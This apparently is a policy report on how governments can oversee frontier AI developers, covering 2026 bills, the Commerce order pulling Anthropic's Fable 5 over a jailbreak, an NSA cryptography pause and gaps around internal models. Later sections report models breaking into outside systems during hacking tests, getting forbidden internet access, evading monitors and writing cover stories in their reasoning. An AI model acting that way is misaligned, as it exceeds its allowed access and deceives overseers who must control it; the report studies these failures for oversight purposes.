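China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, are binding on companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can demand explanations of a model's training data and methods. They can also order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious.

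Article 2 of the measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer could therefore run a powerful model for its own engineers without passing the assessment. Officials could still intervene, because other laws oblige companies to cooperate with the security services, and the Communist Party has organisations inside many large firms. China's leaders have far more of what Mann called despotic power than any Western government, so they can order more than the AI regulations specify.

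### The MONITOR Act and its rivals

In the United States, several members of Congress want to replace these borrowed powers with a law written for AI. Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles it out as a full licensing regime. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models, which independent verification organisations would carry out. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and the government could block a dangerous one. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), published in September, had endorsed placing independent monitors within AI companies.

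Under a licence, the regulator's inaction stops a release, whereas at present it usually lets the release go ahead. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this arrangement suits an uninformed government when a mistake could be catastrophic. Its value still depends on whether the regulator is willing to refuse when the evidence is poor. A requirement tied to release also lets a company train a model and use it internally, then apply for approval months later or never. The rival SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would cover internal deployment too.

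The Ban Superintelligence Act, backed by Senator Bernie Sanders, goes further than MONITOR, the fullest licensing proposal among the three main frontier bills. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Companies would need the department's permission even to work on "advanced" AI, and the department could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology improved. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the department would also have complete access to developers' data centres and digital systems. Because the permits would apply during training, the bill is much stronger than MONITOR before a model's release.

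Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

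None of these bills is law, and a licensing law might face a constitutional challenge because American courts are deeply suspicious of rules that require government permission before speech. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that a licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way.

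The table shows what each power could do at four stages of a model's life. The MONITOR Act is the only proposal in it.

| Power | Training | Internal deployment | Release to customers | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Can bar foreign staff from the weights | Can bar foreign staff from the weights | Can require a licence for foreign users, on disputed legal grounds | Almost no hold on the developer |
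| Defense Production Act | Can demand information; doubtful power to halt | Can demand information; doubtful power to halt | Can demand information and priority for defence orders | Can demand information |
| US emergency economic powers | Only where there is a foreign interest | Only where there is a foreign interest | Might block foreign customers, on disputed legal grounds | Weak, if weights are "informational materials" |
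| FTC | Can demand documents and testimony | Can demand documents and testimony | Can also act against unfair or deceptive practices | Can act against the developer, but cannot retrieve copies |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developer may ask whether its model is covered | No required access | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before partners get the model | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 | Limited by the exclusion for research and development | Uncertain | Can demand information, evaluate, restrict or recall | Can order withdrawal from the EU market, but cannot retrieve copies |
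| UK AISI | Voluntary testing only | Voluntary testing only | Voluntary testing only | Can test public copies |
| China's Interim Measures | None | Exempt | Security assessment for some services; can suspend a service | Can act against public services that use the model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | No approval needed | No approval needed | Approval required | Too late to refuse approval |

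## How government power worked when it was tried in 2026

In 2026, American officials intervened with frontier developers at least three times. They ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models, asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model, and asked several companies to pause research into breaking encryption. The order to Anthropic is by far the best documented.

### The letter to Anthropic

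Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale, with filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the US government,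 was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release.

The trigger came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers were stress-testing Fable when they found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak during a call with the White House about something else, and officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Korean news site Digital Today reports that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings before the administration acted.

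At 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. In a series of calls, Dario Amodei told about six senior officials that the jailbreak was narrow and posed no serious threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Jassy's call.

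Because the letter covered every foreign national and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, the company switched the models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it. That is plausible, since they had spent the day asking for a withdrawal, but if so, they got it because Anthropic couldn't check nationality. A company that could verify passports might have kept Fable running for Americans with the jailbreak still working.

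Inside the company, the order barred foreign employees from using either model but let American employees keep using both. That exception hardly mattered when the worry was hackers abroad, but the order would have done little to contain a model acting against its developer's wishes.

### Nineteen days to restoration

Lifting the order took much longer than issuing it. Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington that Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. The Treasury, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office joined the technical discussions, and Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) mentions "scores of meetings".

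Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the licence requirements later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic put Fable back on sale the next day.

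In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's account of Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic separately promised government testers expanded early access to models, significant computing power, and staff to work alongside them. The government therefore left the dispute more likely to notice future problems, at least security risks in models that Anthropic is about to release.

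### Two accounts of the danger

The administration described the jailbreak as grave. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to the administration, Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible, released Fable anyway, and then refused to fix it.

Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had found a few minor vulnerabilities and that it had not refused to resolve the issue. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders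 ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but others can repeat its tests because most of those models were sold to the public. The government gave the company only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic seems to have the better case on the narrow question of what Amazon's technique exposed.

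Officials may have had a broader worry. One said the model should stay locked down until the government had hardened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* ties the order to suspicions that Mythos had already reached China. If those were the real reasons, Anthropic could have won the argument over Amazon's report and still had its models restricted.

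This episode allows unusually good estimates of both probabilities in Dahl's subtraction. Anthropic declined to withdraw the models in the afternoon, so the chance that it would have done so without an order was close to zero. After the order, it withdrew them the same night, so the government's leverage over the withdrawal was nearly complete. If Anthropic was right, the government had much less leverage over the danger, because a hacker who lost access to Fable could have found the same flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale.

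The government clearly met three of the six conditions for a working power: it decided quickly, issued a binding order and obtained obedience. It could also check the result, since the Commerce Department's testing centre tried out the new safeguards. There is serious doubt about whether it understood the problem, and it noticed the problem largely by luck, through a call about another subject. It had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic had told it the release date several times. A source close to the company says nobody objected.

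### Licensing without a licence

Critics of the order mostly accepted that a government should be able to block a dangerous model. Anthropic said the same, but wanted a statutory process with clear and fair rules. Transformer complained that officials had no formal test or agreed threshold, and that they acted only after customers were using the product. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach "volatile". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the Biden-era reporting scheme, which the same administration had scrapped, was designed to reveal such risks.

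The order also raised suspicions of a grudge against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted in a dispute over military uses of its models. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking capabilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order.

In a remark to Politico quoted by IAPP, a senior administration official defended the export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the Pentagon quarrel had nothing to do with the controls. An official said that the other models fell below the level set by Mythos, and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

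This is a fair answer to the charge of spite. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, so its warning deserved attention, and officials asked before they ordered. But it answers the charge of arbitrariness poorly, because "Mythos level" is not a published threshold and a developer cannot look up whether a new model reaches it.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 suggests that Anthropic's experience influenced it. OpenAI initially limited the model's release at the government's request, without any formal order. The newest OpenAI model in Anthropic's late-June comparisons was GPT-5.5, so OpenAI probably knew what had happened to Anthropic when it made its decision. The request came before general release, when GPT-5.6 had no existing customers to cut off, so agreeing hurt OpenAI much less than withdrawal had hurt Anthropic. Officials needed only the first three conditions and a willing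 company. If OpenAI had refused, they would have had no binding order to fall back on unless they wrote another export-control letter.

It is hard to judge how much difference the request made, because a developer may limit a release for its own reasons, as Anthropic had done in April when it gave its first Mythos model to only 12 launch partners. If there was an even chance that OpenAI would have limited its release anyway, then even a request it was certain to grant would represent leverage of only 0.5.

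Conner called both the Anthropic order and the GPT-5.6 limits de facto licensing, but the term fits GPT-5.6 better. Anthropic heard no objection in June and went ahead, and the government then recalled the product. Later, with GPT-5.6, a developer held back a model because officials had asked it to, which is closer to waiting for permission.

The informal system may go further than the public can see. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than outsiders knew and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If so, officials have more influence before release than the June episode suggests. But the article doesn't name those models or explain how the NSA learned of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency found the problems itself or relied on what developers chose to submit.

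Arbitrary use of power can both increase and reduce the government's leverage. A company that cannot predict what will provoke an order has a reason to consult officials about everything, but also to keep awkward findings to itself, much like the agent in Aghion and Tirole's model. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". The next company to find a flaw in a partner's model may prefer to settle it privately.

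### The pause in cryptography research

In early December, reporters revealed that the NSA had asked leading developers to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The request predated the reports, and according to VandeHei, the companies and the administration had been talking since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that their models were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

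All three companies paused, according to two people cited in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said that Anthropic had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's research had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei is less sure that everyone complied.

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their internal and commercial models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

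The companies neither announced nor denied a pause. They endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like a polite objection. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on 30 November that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards. This seems inconsistent with a complete halt since October, but Anthropic may have finished that work before then, or the pause may have covered only some kinds of research.

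In this episode the government influenced work on models that the public had never used, which makes it more relevant to a loss of control than a product recall would be. The government learned of the issue because the companies came forward, and it was unusually well placed to understand what they said because the NSA specializes in code-breaking. It then reached a decision and asked for a pause, but no binding order is on record. The NSA has drafted rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the industry, and it is considering a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

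It is uncertain whether companies would obey an order to pause research, and checking whether they had would be even harder. When Anthropic withdrew Fable, its customers could see within minutes that it was gone. But a company that has paused a line of research can resume it on its own computers without anyone outside noticing, and the joint statement contains no offer of inspections.

The companies also had their own reasons to cooperate. They depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and both plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. Sam Altman said that the government was right to take such decisions, but called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the state's interest in it is so strong. He might not say the same about a pause in the automated AI research that OpenAI has made a central goal.

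Even if three American companies paused completely, the mathematics would still be available to everyone else. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. One Reuters source said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

### How much a fast response proves

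The speed of Anthropic's compliance supports the view that the state's leverage is real. Anthropic, which investors had just valued at $965 billion, gave up its newest product within an evening, without a court hearing. The EU's procedure normally gives a developer ten working days just to respond. The June letter was a makeshift use of a law written for other purposes, so a power designed for this purpose could presumably work at least as fast. The cryptography pause, if it happened as Reuters describes, shows that officials' leverage also extends to research inside a company.

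A sceptic would point out that Amazon could find the jailbreak in June because Anthropic had released Fable. Outside customers don't test an internal model, and rivals have no reason to call the Treasury about it. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on Fable's cyber safeguards in the month before launch, so the underlying model had probably existed for several weeks by the time Jassy called. If it had been capable of escaping, those weeks would have mattered more than the five hours Anthropic took to obey. Withdrawing Fable also ended the public's access only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

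The two readings concern different conditions, and the sceptic's, noticing the danger, comes first in the chain. A government that always met the other five would still prevent only the disasters it noticed. We cannot judge from the known cases how likely a government is to notice a danger, because one that no official noticed would have produced no letter, phone calls or news story.

The cryptography episode is the best evidence that the chance is higher than the sceptic fears, since three companies apparently reported findings about unreleased models though no law required it. But those companies had recognised what they found, the findings did not reflect badly on them, and they knew the agency would care. A developer whose own model had started to evade its controls would first have to notice, and then decide whether to tell a government that had recently taken a competitor's product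 off the market over a much less serious problem.

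## What governments do not see: models used only inside the company

Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for two days when Amazon's chief executive told the White House about a flaw in its safeguards. Customers complain about released models, academics and rivals test them, and journalists write about them, so officials learn a good deal whether or not the developer wants them to. Outsiders can't scrutinize a model this way when only the developer's staff use it. Kwon and Casper describe information about such models as flowing only outward from the company, and only when the company chooses.

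Regulators of other dangerous industries step in before a product reaches the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration detailed plans before they begin trials. AI companies have few such duties while they build a model and use it internally, when the least is known about its risks.

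### How internal models differ

The model a company sells can be a poor guide to the one it uses internally, partly because the company has less reason to make the internal one safe. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), points out that a safe product protects a company's reputation and pleases its customers, while an internal model has no customers to please. The report was partly speculative, because no company had published much about how it ran its internal models.

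The report suggests that a company might let a model read private code, launch training runs, and add its own code to the company's systems without waiting for a person. Engineers normally review such code first, but a model may soon produce it faster than they can read it. Some employees can rewrite a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, and could tell the model to always act in the employees' interests. Internal models may also call on other models, so a regulator would have to assess a changing network rather than a single product.

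The tasks these models do matter at least as much. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists AI research, generating training data, testing other models, safety research and maintaining the company's core computing systems. If a customer's chatbot misbehaves, the harm usually stops with that customer, but an internal model that misbehaves could plant weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt the data used to train the next model, passing the problem on to it. The paper also covers models that are on sale, because a company can give a released model privileged work that customers never see.

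### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper looked for rules on internal deployment in the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, the new laws in California and New York, and a federal bill. They found three kinds of gaps.

The rules often leave unclear which internal models they cover. Kwon and Casper read the EU's Act as covering most internal models that do real work, since a company that builds a model into a system "for own use" arguably places it on the market. But the Act's preamble exempts purely internal processes, which weighs against this reading. California and New York attach some duties to "extensive" internal use, but neither state defines "extensive". Legislators could instead base duties on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems, but officials would then depend on the company for that information. A limit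 on the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might not correspond closely to the danger.

Compliance checks also happen at fixed points in time, while internal models keep changing. Customers want a product that behaves the same way next month, but engineers can retrain an internal model daily, connect it to new tools and split it into several variants. If each working day's changes raise a model's score on a hacking test by 1%, the score will be 82% higher after a quarter of about 60 working days, even though no single change seemed worth reporting. The EU's code tries to address this by requiring a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer decides what counts as material. An experiment may also become a deployment gradually, with no clear start date.

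The last gap is that regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Under the EU's code, for example, a developer must give the AI Office a detailed report on each model it places on the market, but for a purely internal model, officials mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

### The Risk Evaluation Act and the circular problem

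These gaps create the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe, in which officials need information before they can demand it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is a good example because its powers look so strong.

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations and uses it only to automate its own research. The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires their developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights "on request". A developer that fails to do so may not deploy its model. But the bill defines deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so the ban does not affect this company.

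The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, for failing to take part or to hand over material. Kwon and Casper therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that it has no means of enforcement against a model like this. The weak point is detection, because officials must ask for a model's details to get them, and they will ask only if they already know enough to suspect that there is something to ask about.

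A determined Energy Secretary could partly get around this problem. The bill does not require a request to name a particular model, and few companies can afford training on this scale, so the Secretary could write to all of them every month and ask for a list of their models above the threshold. An honest company would probably answer, though it might argue that a private research tool is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the bill's definition requires. To rebut that, the department would need to know what the tool does.

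A dishonest company could leave a model off the list. If it had a 5% chance of being caught after a year, the minimum fine would have an expected cost of about $18 million, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions it takes to develop a leading system. Officials also couldn't send a letter to a developer they had never heard of. New York addresses this by requiring large developers to register, but registration doesn't identify their internal models.

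MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill but criticizes it for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before staff start using a model. If developers had to disclose at those points, officials would not have to guess when to ask.

### Research that speeds up out of sight

Apollo's report argues that this blind spot could grow. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at a frontier developer, so a model that could do their work might be worth more inside the company than on sale, especially since rivals could buy access to it and catch up. The company therefore has reason to keep the model to itself and use it to build a better one, which would do the research even faster.

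Outsiders have so far followed AI progress fairly well by watching releases. If a developer went through three generations of models between releases, a government planning from public models would be planning for outdated technology. Stix and colleagues also worry about "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model used in research could gather computing power and influence its successors while the people nominally in charge saw only good results.

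The argument depends on companies holding models back, and the evidence that they do is mixed. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) finds that such periods later became shorter. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Commercial pressure to release seems to have been stronger than Apollo expected.

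But when research is faster, a company makes more progress each week. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. If all of the company's research had sped up by that much, it would have made as much progress in six weeks as it previously made in 24, which is close to the interval for GPT-4. The actual speedup is probably smaller, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Anthropic also gave the model only to selected partners when it announced it, so it was still not open to general scrutiny.

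By November the gap between internal and public models had apparently become large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous and give no measurement of the gap, but the companies' own mathematical results support them. For instance, an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

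Staff at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Apollo had expected companies to do this for commercial advantage, but these employees were worried about safety. The effect on governments would be much the same, because a company that withheld its most dangerous models from the public would also hide them from everyone who might report a problem. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

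### How the summer's intrusions came to light

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of outside organisations in 2026, during tests of the models' hacking ability. The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that took effect at release would never have applied to it.

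| Event | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents get forbidden internet access | May | A team noticed in late May; leaders missed its significance | August, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face, without the models' names; 21 July, from OpenAI |
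| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | September, from Anthropic |

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July, after an outage, and resumed its hacking tests two days later. Agents were back on the internet the day after that. OpenAI made its public statement eight weeks after the first sighting in May.

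Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs, which the company began only because OpenAI had made its announcement. Of the three organisations affected, the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. The search missed the January intrusion, which staff found while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

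When the Commerce Department's June order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a jailbreak, Claude models had already broken into real systems in January and April. Anthropic did not yet know about these break-ins, and nothing in the published accounts of the order suggests that officials did.

Officials mostly learned of the intrusions from the companies' announcements, though there may have been earlier private warnings that nobody has published. The day after OpenAI's statement, Congressman Jay Obernolte cited it at a House hearing as a reason to support the government's testing centre, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August. In one case a government body found the problem itself. UK AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on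 the live internet during the institute's own tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

The known cases are a small part of the total. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models, for example, bypassed safeguards or tried to avoid monitors. Many of these episodes had not become public. The problem may be less serious than it sounds, because companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, some designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm. But a government would need records that the companies hold to judge this for itself.

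### Hidden, unasked or unknown

A government may be ignorant about an internal model because the company is hiding something, because nobody has asked, or because the company does not know either. These cases differ in how the company would respond if an official asked it directly, with a heavy penalty for lying. A company with something to hide would lie or refuse to answer, one that had simply never been asked would answer, and one that did not know would honestly say it had nothing to report.

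There is little evidence of deliberate concealment. In September a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), that AI companies had not been "fully transparent" about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The letter mentions whistleblowers but gives no details. Companies do control when they reveal information. Three days after OpenAI's first statement, Fortune (2026) noted that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report appeared on 26 August. Some delay may be reasonable while a company establishes the facts, but companies also have motives to stay quiet. Charnock and colleagues point out that disclosure can expose research strategy to rivals and attract regulators. Successful concealment leaves no record, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it is rare.

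Governments lack much of the information about internal models because no one has required companies to provide it. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking how long internal models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much of a company's computing power goes to models that the public can't use. Companies could probably answer much of this from their own records, and an official with the authority to ask might have the answers within weeks.

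The Commerce Department could not have uncovered the Claude intrusions in June by asking Anthropic, which would have truthfully said that it knew of no case in which its models had broken into a real company. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. After the first search missed the January case, the company scanned about 481 million records and had an AI model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

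Even after the records were found, they were hard to interpret. In July Anthropic had described the intrusions as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation because it had concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that their targets were real. One type of automated monitor that the company tested afterwards would still have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real system was at risk. The employees who spoke to Mills in November said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for human monitors. If so, companies may come to know less about their own models as the models improve.

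OpenAI's experience in May does not fit neatly into any single category, because some employees knew of the problem but the responsible leaders did not grasp it. If an official had asked OpenAI about it in June, the answer might have depended on who drafted the reply.

The right remedy depends on why the government doesn't know. Fines and protection for whistleblowers can discourage concealment, and a legal duty to answer deals with unasked questions. These measures do little about a company's own ignorance, which explains most of the intrusions that became public in 2026. Reducing that ignorance requires a search, either by the company under a legal duty or by outsiders with access to the records.

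### What leaks and voluntary disclosure supply

Governments are less isolated than all this may suggest. More than two dozen people talked to Mills. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview, including its leap in hacking ability, even though it did not put the model on general sale. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The NSA reportedly examines unreleased models. The companies also came forward about cryptography without being legally required to.

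Kwon and Casper's claim that internal models produce no outside signals is too strong if taken literally. By December 2026, any attentive government knew that the leading developers had powerful unreleased models and roughly what those models were good at.

The existing channels are much worse at revealing a particular danger in time to act on it. An official who read in November that some models were hard to contain did not learn which models, where they were running or what they had permission to do. An order based on that story could easily shut down the wrong model. Voluntary access also lasts only as long as the company agrees to it. METR's investigation of the Claude intrusions began with an eight-week agreement, though the two sides can extend it.

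Employees can supply the missing details, but first they have to recognise that something is wrong, understand why it matters outside the company and accept the risk to their careers. A member of the OpenAI team that saw the forbidden internet access in May could have called an official, but would first have had to see it as more than a strange fault in a test, which the company's leaders failed to do. No one at Anthropic could have leaked the Opus 4.6 intrusion between January and August, because no one there knew about it.

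## Whether governments have the staff to understand what they are told

An engineer who calls the government about a strange test result needs to reach someone who can tell whether it matters. That person then needs the power to act, or a superior who will listen. A testing body can lack expertise, authority or access to the people who decide. More funding can add expertise, up to a point, but authority usually requires legislation, and access depends on whom a president or minister trusts.

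Experts are scarce in government because most of them work for the companies. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described technical knowledge of advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of firms, with the government trying to catch up. Testing a model also takes a lot of skilled labour. According to IFP, another think tank, evaluators must try different set-ups to get a model's best performance, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, used brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

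### Money and staff at CAISSI

Congress gave CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, brought the centre's budget that year to about $15 million.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times the American centre's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published in November, puts it at eight times. The ratios differ because Transformer includes the loan in the American figure, making it $15 million, while ABC News leaves it out and uses $10 million. The two accounts roughly agree about Britain, implying funding of about $90 million and $80 million respectively. The lower American figure is probably the better one now, because the loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the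 second of which ended on 30 September. The gap is far wider relative to total government spending. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain by that measure.

The best available count of CAISSI's staff is an estimate from its budget. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, then adds 10% for other overheads and 18% on top of that for contractors and computing. At those rates, a budget of $15 million would support about 33 people, and $10 million about 22. The true number could be somewhat higher, because IFP applies a senior civil servant's salary to everyone. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, which would mean at least 100 if CAISSI has 33.

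Transformer's sources rate CAISI's employees among the strongest technical staff in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. But CAISI has few such people, so a few resignations could remove much of its expertise.

### Directors, publications and the White House

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of the company. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports an official's statement that everyone had understood the appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then also became the centre's acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks,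 but the centre still had none in November.

Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* recalls that in early 2025 the new administration seemed ready to dismiss federal employees still on probation, who included virtually everyone at the institute. The dismissals never came, but a researcher choosing between CAISSI and a much better-paid job at a developer has reason to take the episode into account.

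In June 2026 the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The centre still released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model with public weights, in July, but in late November that was still the only news item on NIST's page for the centre. UK AISI published its own tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

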